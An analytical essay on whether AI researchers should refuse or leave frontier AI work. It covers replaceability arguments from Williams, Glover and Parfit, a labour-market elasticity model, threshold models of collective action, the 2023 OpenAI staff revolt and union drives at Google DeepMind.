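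The clearest difference between the cases is therefore whether the objectors were free to speak. In 1944, 1945 and 1949 officials could ignore them without explaining themselves to anyone. In 1957 and 1985 governments had to reply in public, as Google later did over Project Maven, its contract with the Pentagon. This comparison needs some caution, because the later objectors also lived in peacetime and had powerful political allies, which would have helped them anyway. Even their speaking out did not get a weapon cancelled, though it did bring assurances, slower growth and a better-informed public.

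Technical objections gave people who did not share the objectors' morals a reason to listen. They worked best for Parnas, who argued from the limits of what testing could ever establish, so his case did not depend on what was invented next. The hydrogen bomb's opponents had a weaker technical argument because one good idea could overturn it.

A government can also find technical experts who disagree with the objectors. Oppenheimer and three colleagues answered Franck in 1945, Teller and Lawrence answered Oppenheimer in 1949, and the rest of Parnas's panel answered him. In each dispute, eminent scientists told the officials in charge that they could go ahead, and the officials were free to pick the advice they preferred.

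## Does refusing make a difference if someone else will take the job?

When scientists declined weapons work, somebody else usually did it anyway. AI researchers hear that the same would happen if they refused: the company would call the next candidate, and a researcher who turned down a job she thought dangerous would have given up a large salary for nothing.

People who argue that someone else will take the job often confuse whether an employee's refusal changes what happens with whether taking part is wrong. Taking part could be wrong even if her refusal changed nothing, so she could be fully replaceable and still have a good reason to say no.

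### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support them, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the job will certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He wants George partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

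Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. By that standard, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed later. Williams thought utilitarians would have to find this answer obvious, and he doubted it was even correct.

Williams objected that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he called negative responsibility. If only the resulting state of the world matters, it makes no difference whether George or his rival does the research. But most people think each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. Williams connected this idea with integrity, which he understood as acting from the commitments that make up one's life. Opposition to these weapons is one of George's commitments. If he were a utilitarian, he could keep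 it only when no sufficiently zealous rival wanted the same job.

A utilitarian can reply that Williams left out some consequences, such as the job making George miserable or encouraging other chemists to accept similar work. Williams answered that the evidence for such indirect effects is usually poor, and that people demand less of it when the effect supports the respectable answer. A utilitarian also can't easily rely on George's misery. If taking the job was right, and George feels wretched because he believes it was wrong, his feeling rests on a mistake and should not count for much.

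A harsher reply is that George is squeamish and expects other people to suffer so that he can keep his conscience clean. Williams discussed this charge mainly through a second example, in which a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. He thought the charge could unsettle people, but that it works only on someone who already regards his moral feelings as unpleasant sensations to weigh against other things. George's reluctance, by contrast, expresses his belief that the work is wrong.

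In the example, George knows who will replace him and how that man will behave, so any reason he still has to refuse must come from something other than the results. A researcher with an offer from an AI company rarely knows either of these things. Her refusal might change the outcome, so she should examine the kind of confident prediction the older chemist makes.

### Small shares in a large harm

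Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He pointed out that if the excuse works for a weapons scientist, it works for almost anybody, since someone will always agree to be a hired killer or a police torturer. But he found it surprisingly hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

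Glover first dealt with a related excuse, that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The following week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, a person who contributes a hundredth of it is responsible for that hundredth, even if nobody could detect it alone. He called this the principle of divisibility.

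He did not apply the principle to all-or-nothing results such as elections, where a vote has no direct effect unless it decides the winner. The probability of an AI disaster is a matter of degree, and so is the time available to prepare for it, even if the disaster itself might look all-or-nothing. The principle therefore applies, and a researcher who is one of a thousand people working on a model cannot excuse herself on the grounds that her part is small.

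Divisibility gives no reason to refuse if someone else will do the same work, because the total harm stays the same. Asking what would happen if everyone behaved like this gives no reason either. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argued that the question has to describe the act fully. If every chemist took a weapons job whenever an equally qualified chemist would otherwise take it, nothing would change.

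Glover therefore looked at the side effects of the choice. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, whereas his replacement probably was not choosing jobs by their usefulness and might have done nothing valuable elsewhere. Accepting the job makes the field slightly more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgement, while refusing it on principle makes the field slightly less so and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

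The scientist might also plan to take the job and work as slowly as he can without being fired, but Glover warned that constant deception is hard to confine to one part of a person's life. Glover admitted that side effects would not always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing, and then the consequences could favour taking the job.

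Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed that dividing credit or blame can mislead people. Suppose it takes four rescuers to save a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, or I could save ten other people by myself while a fifth rescuer takes my place at the mine. My share of the mine rescue seems to be twenty-five lives. But the miners will live either way, so the replaceability argument is correct in this case and I should save the ten.

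Parfit also thought that an act can be wrong because of the set of acts it belongs to. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. The combined pain is agonizing, and Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly because they know that they are together inflicting great suffering.

Parfit's reasoning about sets of acts applies directly to large AI projects, where hundreds of people each do a part that the project could manage without. If the harm would not have happened had they all declined, each of them may have done wrong by joining in. The reasoning is harder to apply to replacements. George's rival has not done anything yet. And if a second full staff of willing researchers were waiting, the harm would have happened even if the entire first staff had refused, so it is no longer clear from Parfit's reasoning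 whether the people who took the jobs did wrong.

### Taking part when the outcome is the same

Some people would refuse even if someone else would take the job. Glover named their view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can decline to take part in a lie even if the lie goes on to rule the world. People who hold this view can care about consequences and still refuse to cause bad ones themselves.

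Glover was unpersuaded. He thought the principle relied on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and knowingly letting it happen. He also answered Williams that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone who recoils from experiments on animals may think about the medical benefits and decide that he overreacted. Glover suspected that people let their admiration for the character of those who refuse lead them to think that the refusal was right. He added that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance was a poor example of a pointless gesture, because it had enormous effects in Russia.

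His objections are strongest when refusing harms someone else, as it would the nineteen prisoners. An AI researcher who turns down a job usually bears the loss herself. If the outcome really would be the same either way, her refusal leaves no one else worse off, and it is hard to accuse her of putting her conscience before other people's lives. The difficult cases are those like George's, in which refusing makes things worse.

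The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which did much to popularise replaceability, has come to a similar position. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) rejected the idea that people can, in most circumstances, ignore the direct harm of their job because someone else would do it. Its current guide to AI jobs says there is a strong common-sense case for avoiding harmful work even if it would get done anyway.

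Complicity also comes in degrees. The engineer who designs a dangerous training run contributes more directly than the accountant who pays her, and she is better placed to know what the run will do. How much a person would lose by refusing also matters. George, who has poor health, a strained family and only one job offer, has a much better excuse than a machine-learning researcher with several offers.

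### How much labour a refusal removes

The claim that someone else will take the job is a prediction about the labour market. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, 80,000 Hours, 2014) applies a simple economic model of such predictions to career choice. When one person withdraws from an occupation, the wage rises slightly. This attracts some new workers but also leads employers to hire fewer people than they otherwise would. How much labour is lost depends on the relative sizes of these two responses.

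The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers that employers want falls after the same rise. Suppose an occupation has N workers and one withdraws.

1. At the old wage, employers want N workers and can find only N − 1, so they are one short.
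2. They bid up pay by a small proportion, g. The higher pay attracts e_s × g × N extra workers and leads employers to give up e_d × g × N posts.
3. Pay stops rising when these two responses together close the gap of one worker: (e_s + e_d) × g × N = 1. So g × N = 1 / (e_s + e_d).
4. Total employment falls by the number of posts that employers gave up, which is e_d × g × N, or **e_d / (e_s + e_d)**.

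In a hypothetical occupation of 1,000 people, where the elasticity of labour demand (e_d) is 0.5 and the elasticity of labour supply (e_s) is 2, one refusal raises pay by 0.04 per cent. The higher pay attracts 0.8 of a worker, and employers cut the remaining 0.2 of a post. If few other people can do the work, so that e_s is only 0.2, pay rises by about 0.14 per cent. This attracts only 0.29 of a worker, and employment falls by 0.71 of a worker.

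These figures are averages, since a company can only cut whole posts. Most single refusals will change nothing, but an occasional one will lead an employer to cancel a post. If a thousand refusals would eliminate two hundred posts, each eliminates 0.2 on average. A person who doesn't know whether her refusal will lead to a cancelled post should count it as eliminating that average.

In the model, the simple slogan is right when the number of places is fixed. If regulators limit training places for doctors to a set number, an applicant who withdraws is fully replaced. At the other extreme, some employers hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Such an employer has no queue of acceptable candidates, so a refusal reduces its staff by nearly one person.

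Nobody can simply look up the right figure for AI researchers. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan found few estimates for particular occupations, and studies of how readily nurses move to individual hospitals reached very different results. Indirect evidence suggests that the supply of AI researchers is tight. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* calls good researchers "nearly irreplaceable". Both argue for political action that would be easier if researchers were scarce, but the companies' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest scarcity.

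The loss also depends on the company's demand for workers, not just their scarcity. A company that regards a project as essential may pay almost any price for staff, which makes e_d small. If e_d is 0.05 and e_s is 0.2, the loss falls back to 0.2 of a worker, because the company outbids someone else for the people it needs. Very high pay is therefore ambiguous evidence, since it may mean that replacements hardly exist or that the company will hire one however much it has to pay.

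Employers can also reorganise the work. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes how employers who are short of doctoral scientists revise job descriptions and give some tasks to technicians. Over several years, high pay will also draw more students into the field, so the elasticity of labour supply (e_s) should rise. A refusal probably removes more labour in its first months than later, so its most likely effect on the project is a delay.

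The result also depends on whether the researcher leaves and where she goes. If she moves from one frontier developer to another, she hurts her old employer, but the industry keeps her labor. If she stays and declines a single task, her manager may give it to a colleague the same day. The company then loses something only if the colleague does the task less well or has to put aside other important work.

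### Who does the work instead

The formula counts workers but not how well or how carefully they work. A company's first choice is usually better than its second, so refusing reduces harmful work by more than the formula implies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) argues that a job offer is evidence that the recipient would do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the job is harmful.

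Refusing can instead make things worse if the replacement is less cautious. George's rival was more dangerous because he was keener on the work. An AI researcher who worries about accidents may report a bad test result that her replacement would ignore.

An invented example combines these factors. Suppose she would do 10 units of work, each carrying 1 unit of risk. Her replacements are 90 per cent as productive, but each unit of their work carries 1.5 units of risk. The elasticity of demand is 0.5, as before.

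| If she refuses | Many others can do the work (e_s = 2) | Few others can (e_s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement labour, in workers | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Units of work done | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Units of risk (10 if she accepts) | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Risk per unit at which refusing would backfire | above 1.4 | above 3.9 |

In the first column, her refusal slightly increases the risk, even though less work gets done. In the second, it cuts the risk by more than half, and her replacements would have to be almost four times as dangerous before refusing increased the risk. So the argument for taking a job to keep it from someone worse holds only if the replacement would be much less careful and replacements are easy to find.

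It also requires a job in which care makes a difference. The person who decides whether a model has passed a safety test can use her judgement every week. An engineer who makes the training code run faster has little opportunity to do so cautiously, and any replacement would speed up the training in much the same way. The table also leaves out what someone who refuses does instead. If she goes to work for an outside body that tests models for dangers, the benefit of that work counts in favour of refusing.

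### Staying to influence the company

Many people at AI companies say they work there because they believe they can make the technology safer, a more hopeful reason than keeping out someone worse. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the best available for reducing the risk of catastrophe, including research on controlling AI systems, work on safety policies and information security. Insiders have stronger models, more computing power and better access to the people whose decisions they want to influence. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

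An insider may also be present at a crisis. Her caution might change nothing for years, but she might then be the person who sees an alarming result and has the authority to stop a run. Having her there can be worthwhile even if this is very unlikely to happen.

But a conscientious employee can act as a check only if she is still willing to act when the time comes. People adopt the opinions of those around them, and 80,000 Hours reports that some of the people it consulted warned against these jobs for that reason. Pay that rewards staying also makes it harder to leave. A researcher who has spent four years telling her friends that her company is the responsible one would have to admit that she was wrong. The record is not encouraging either. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, employees threatened to leave, which helped to bring him back.

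A cautious employee may also lead customers, officials and job applicants to trust the company more by working there, which is the side effect Glover described in weapons research. Joining may also affect how freely she speaks. Carlsmith wrote that he had shown his announcement to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. This was an ordinary courtesy and does not suggest that anyone censored him, but an outside critic would not owe the company the same courtesy.

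If a cautious employee stays at an AI company and eventually leaves, the company keeps whatever she contributed to its models but loses her caution. In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems, resigned and cited a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Their years there may still have been worthwhile, since published safety research remains useful after the researchers leave, but influence that depends on being present when decisions are made doesn't last in the same way.

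80,000 Hours' advice on working at AI companies has become more wary. An older version of its guide, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security as an advantage. Koehler (2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*) explained that events over the following year had made the organisation more concerned about these employers. The guide now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, although it may be a bonus.

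Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It supports some people taking jobs that directly reduce risk, but advises against most other roles, including marketing, fundraising and research to make models more powerful, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It advises those who join to keep savings and friends outside the company and be ready to quit. In October 2026 Wiblin went further in an article for staff at AI companies. According to the article's summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive*, they should reconsider whether their current project is their best opportunity to delay self-improving AI or to keep self-improvement from going disastrously wrong, and move immediately if it is not.

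*Several promising software engineers have asked me* says the answer to whether to work at a frontier developer is "always 'No'", because these companies mainly speed up AI and none is on track to make it safe. That conclusion follows if every job there mostly helps the companies move faster. It is less convincing for someone who protects models from theft, since stolen models would be dangerous however responsible their developer was.

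The argument for staying is stronger when it rests on work the researcher can point to than on influence she expects to have someday. A sensible precaution is for her to write down in advance what would make her leave and give the list to someone outside the company. If those things happen and she finds reasons to stay anyway, that person can at least ask whether the reasons are new since she wrote the list.

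### When a company makes the same argument

AI companies also argue that if a careful company stopped, a less careful rival would build the technology instead, so the careful company should stay at the front. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains the commercial pressure behind this. Each week that a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers.

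In one respect, companies have a better case than a single employee for continuing work that others would do anyway. If a large developer closed, its rivals could hire its staff, rent its computing capacity and serve its customers, so they might replace much of its work within a year or two. A leading company can also set an example. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 policy of linking safety measures to its models' capabilities seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies.

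But the labour-market formula assumes that each participant is too small to affect how the others behave. This holds for a single chemist, but the few companies leading AI development are each large enough to influence their rivals. When one of them announces a more powerful model, its rivals speed up, and investors give them the money to do so. The company therefore helps create the race it uses to justify its own pace. Slowing down could have the reverse effect, by making it easier for others to slow down too.

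Glover called this sort of feedback a spiral, and the companies' own rules could produce one. Rodriguez says OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If every developer had such a rule, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

The claim that the rival is less careful also needs evidence. George's adviser knew the other candidate, but an AI company cannot see its competitors' private safety work and has a large financial interest in concluding that they are less careful. If three companies each say that they must stay ahead because both of the others are less careful, at least two of them are wrong. The facts about a rival can also change, as Rotblat found at Los Alamos.

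A company also has more choices than George, who could only accept or decline. It can stay in business and train its next model more slowly, and Rodriguez notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026. It can promise to stop if its main rivals stop, or ask governments to impose the same limit on everyone. Competition law may make direct agreements between companies difficult, but it does not stop them from lobbying for a binding rule. If a company defends its work by saying that rivals would do it anyway, opposing such rules helps keep that true.

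If taking part is wrong in itself, a company has less excuse for it than an employee does. George would have joined a laboratory that other people had founded, at a time when his family needed the money. A frontier developer raises the capital, chooses the goal and creates the jobs that its employees say somebody else would fill.

An employee who relies on both arguments should therefore check them separately. Her company might easily replace her even if no worse company would take its place. If so, she loses the best justification for a job that mainly helps the company succeed, and can argue only that her own part makes no difference.

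## When do enough employees act together to force a decision?

A company can usually replace one researcher who refuses a task, but it can't replace several hundred on the same day. Getting several hundred to act together is hard because each person who might join wants to know how many others will. Signing a letter is fairly safe when two thousand people sign it, but twenty signers are easy to single out. As a result, nobody may act even when hundreds of employees would if the others did.

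### Granovetter's thresholds

The standard model of this problem comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. Someone with a high threshold may be frightened, have a family to support or care only mildly about the cause, and the threshold alone doesn't show which.

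In his example, a hundred people are standing in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all hundred have joined.

Suppose someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals, and the altered one as solid citizens with one demented troublemaker among them.

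The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r(t) has joined at time t, the share at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and growth stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Suppose the thresholds of a hundred people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the process stops at about 4 people, but with a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both groups, but the second has a few more people who will act early.

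A letter with nine signatures is therefore poor evidence that only nine people agree with it. The outcome also depends heavily on whose threshold changes. In Granovetter's example, a company could prevent the revolt by reassuring one likely early signer, without changing anyone else's mind.

In the simple form of the model, everyone has equal influence and can see how many others have joined. Neither is true of an AI company, where a chief scientist's signature may persuade more colleagues than those of fifty new recruits.

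### Hidden opinions

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran examined why revolutions surprise even people with excellent information. He noted that a CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, yet the Shah fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

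Kuran's explanation was that people hide views they think are unpopular, which he called preference falsification. In his model, a person gains or loses reputation according to how many others openly take the same side, and also suffers from pretending to believe something she doesn't. She ignores her own effect on the outcome because one voice rarely matters. While the opposition looks small, most of its sympathisers keep quiet. If a minor event makes it look slightly larger, those who most dislike pretending speak out, which makes it safer for the next group to do the same. Opinion then seems to change suddenly, though few people may have changed their minds.

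Something similar happened at Anthropic in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* describes a staff group chat in which one colleague wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". This is a milder case than Iran, since the staff in the chat had hidden their worries from the public but not from one another.

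An open letter can show a group how many of its members agree. More than a thousand staff at frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One of them, the researcher John Schulman, said he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge". Each signer learns that others share her view and that those others now know they are not alone.

But people also pretend to support a movement that seems to be winning. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini once the Shah looked likely to lose. An outsider can therefore misjudge employees' views from a nearly unanimous letter as badly as from their silence.

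### What raises and lowers thresholds at an AI company

A researcher with unvested equity has a higher threshold because she forfeits the equity if the company dismisses her. Immigration rules can raise her threshold further. A foreign researcher on an American H-1B work visa usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country, so she risks more than an American colleague who signs the same letter. Granovetter likewise expected that teachers without tenure would need to see more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured teachers would.

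Secrecy between teams makes it harder to gather enough employees to force a decision. If twelve people know about a dangerous training plan, only those twelve can object to it, and they can't recruit others without breaking the company's rules. The rules have this effect even if they exist only to keep rivals from stealing the plan.

Organisers can help by keeping names secret until an agreed number of people have signed. Someone who would sign alongside two hundred colleagues can then sign before them without risking exposure as one of only three signatories. However, management can doubt the signatures until it sees the names. Legal protection reduces the expected harm from retaliation, provided staff know about it and trust it. Modest demands also help. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, a request employees could endorse without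 wanting their employer to slow down now.

An outside offer makes losing a job less damaging. Such offers help collective action most when one employer promises to hire everyone, because then nobody has to worry about being left behind or resigning alone.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its directors were supposed to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. The four who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said publicly that Altman had lacked candour with the board (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but they gave no examples. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he quit in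 protest.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back, but on Sunday evening it appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch, in her place. Shortly before midnight, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. Microsoft had already invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

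On Monday morning, OpenAI staff released a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. The letter had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

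The organisers launched with 500 names, so they had already passed the early stages at which most petitions fail. Journalists published the running total, which let employees see how many colleagues had joined. Executives had signed too, so a junior researcher who added her name was agreeing with her managers.

Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. In the letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, the signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for every OpenAI employee. Staff also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were still trying to bring him back and that Microsoft had signalled it would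 not stand in the way. Employees could therefore protect their shares by signing the letter, even though they were threatening to leave.

Many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft probably didn't want to go. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), relaying interviews by Business Insider, reports that staff had little enthusiasm for Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic. Wccftech adds that Microsoft's offer was only verbal and that one employee doubted the company would compensate them for their lost equity. But OpenAI's directors couldn't safely test whether the staff were bluffing, since losing even half of them would have crippled the company.

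The three outside directors held out into Tuesday. Late that night, less than five days after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced that he would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman.

This was a reversal, the highest grade of outcome, and the evidence that staff helped cause it is unusually good. The result closely matched the staff's main demand, and Taylor was one of two independent directors they had asked for by name, according to Mobile World Live. But the board was also under pressure from investors, who were weighing legal action, according to Fortune (2023), and from Microsoft's offer. That offer threatened OpenAI mainly because nearly all staff seemed ready to accept it, so the contributions of staff and investors are hard to separate.

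### Pressure to sign

Some employees felt pressured to sign, according to Wccftech. By Monday night only 23 employees had not signed, and they had reason to worry about Altman's return. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that staff had heard the company would collapse unless he came back, and that some were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against people. She lost her board seat in the dispute, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account fits Kuran's model.

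The final 97 per cent therefore overstates how many people sincerely wanted Altman back, though this doesn't mean most signers were unwilling. About 500 signed before the letter was public, when the total was still well short of the full staff, and many had both financial and sincere reasons.

Sutskever had worked with OpenAI's employees for years but misjudged how they would react to Sam Altman's dismissal. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly about it either way.

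### Staff against the board

The OpenAI revolt is the clearest case of AI staff forcing a decision. The board had the formal authority to remove Altman as chief executive, and his staff helped to overturn its decision in less than five days. This complicates the hope that employees will restrain a reckless company, because the staff used their power against the body that was meant to oversee the chief executive.

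A more sympathetic reading is that the staff were correcting a badly made and badly explained decision. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Employees Call For Board To Resign* (2023) reprinted their complaint that the way the board had dismissed Altman "jeopardized all of this work". They also complained that the directors had given them no written evidence for the board's allegations, despite many requests. PYMNTS reported that even Shear, whom the board had chosen, promised to investigate a process that had "seriously damaged our trust". The staff also asked for new independent directors, so they were not rejecting oversight altogether.

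Later findings support part of this reading. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and the company published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. They found that the old board had acted within its authority but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They also found that his conduct did not require his removal. However, the new board owed its position to the revolt and did not release the full report.

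Other evidence suggests that the directors had more reason to act than the staff knew. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accusers had tried to remove Altman, but the employees could not weigh their accusations before signing.

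The staff immediately demanded that Altman be reinstated. If they had mainly wanted to repair the process, they could have asked the board to publish its reasons and appoint an outside investigator before anyone decided whether he should return. The directors deserve much of the blame because they left the staff to choose between an unexplained accusation and a leader they knew. But employees can't reliably check a chief executive if they hear mostly his side of a dispute and stand to lose a great deal of money if he leaves.

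### Money on the other side

The sums at stake have grown since then. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion, nearly six times the valuation in the 2023 deal. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. Isaac and Conger reported in September 2026 that both companies planned to go public soon.

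In 2023 the staff's demand served their financial interests. In a dispute over safety, the two would usually conflict. Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $4 million, half of them unvested. Resigning would cost her $2 million. If she stays and helps to win a delay that lowers the company's value by 10 per cent, she loses $400,000 but keeps her job. Employees usually keep their vested equity when they resign, but owning it still gives them a reason to want the company to grow quickly.

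Wealth can also make people more independent. If the same researcher has already sold her vested shares for $2 million, the delay costs her only $200,000, and she could live on her savings for years if the company dismissed her. A stock market listing may therefore discourage dissent while staff wait for it and encourage dissent once they can sell. Nobody can tell from the 2023 revolt how OpenAI's employees would behave if their demand would make them poorer.

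### Who stays, and what they believe

People who think building frontier AI is wrong rarely apply to these companies, and some employees who come to that view leave, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict. But many worried employees stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, stayed when Coxon left. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

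Employees can worry about AI without wanting to stop their employer. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the current pace "frankly terrifying" but added that no single company or country could solve the problem. Someone who believes this has little reason to join a refusal at one company, because she expects its rivals to carry on. She has a better reason to petition a government, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did. Some staff have gone further and urged their own executives to pause, according to Isaac and Conger.

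Surveys give only a rough idea of how common these views are. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The respondents came from the whole field, so their answers may not reflect the views of staff at a few companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier developers and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This sample is closer to the right population, but it is small and includes academics.

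None of these figures measures willingness to act. A more useful survey would ask employees anonymously what they believe, what they think their colleagues believe, and how many colleagues would have to refuse a task before they would refuse too. If most employees privately favoured a pause but assumed that few others did, publishing the results could reduce the number of colleagues they would wait for.

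### Unions

A union offers a permanent answer to the threshold problem because its members can vote before anyone acts and then stop work together, so nobody has to begin a strike alone. But few tech workers have joined one. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official American figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are unionised, against about 10 per cent in other jobs. It links the difference to high pay and stock options.

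The most advanced attempt to organise staff at a frontier developer is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the union on behalf of at least 1,000 staff. They mainly objected to military uses of their work. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands, including an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Staff also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to significantly improve products such as the Gemini assistant.

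Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. The talks did not produce an agreement, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, includes both sides' accounts of the talks. A union official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. The company said it had listened to employees who wanted a union and to those who opposed one, and had acted in good faith throughout.

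Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that employees were expecting a vote, so they had not yet won recognition. The 98 per cent figure is a poor guide to how that vote will go because only union members took part. In November, staff at the British offices of the games company Rockstar rejected union recognition by 75.3 per cent on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar is not a frontier AI company, and it had dismissed 31 union members a year earlier, but the vote shows that committed organisers may not represent the views of most staff.

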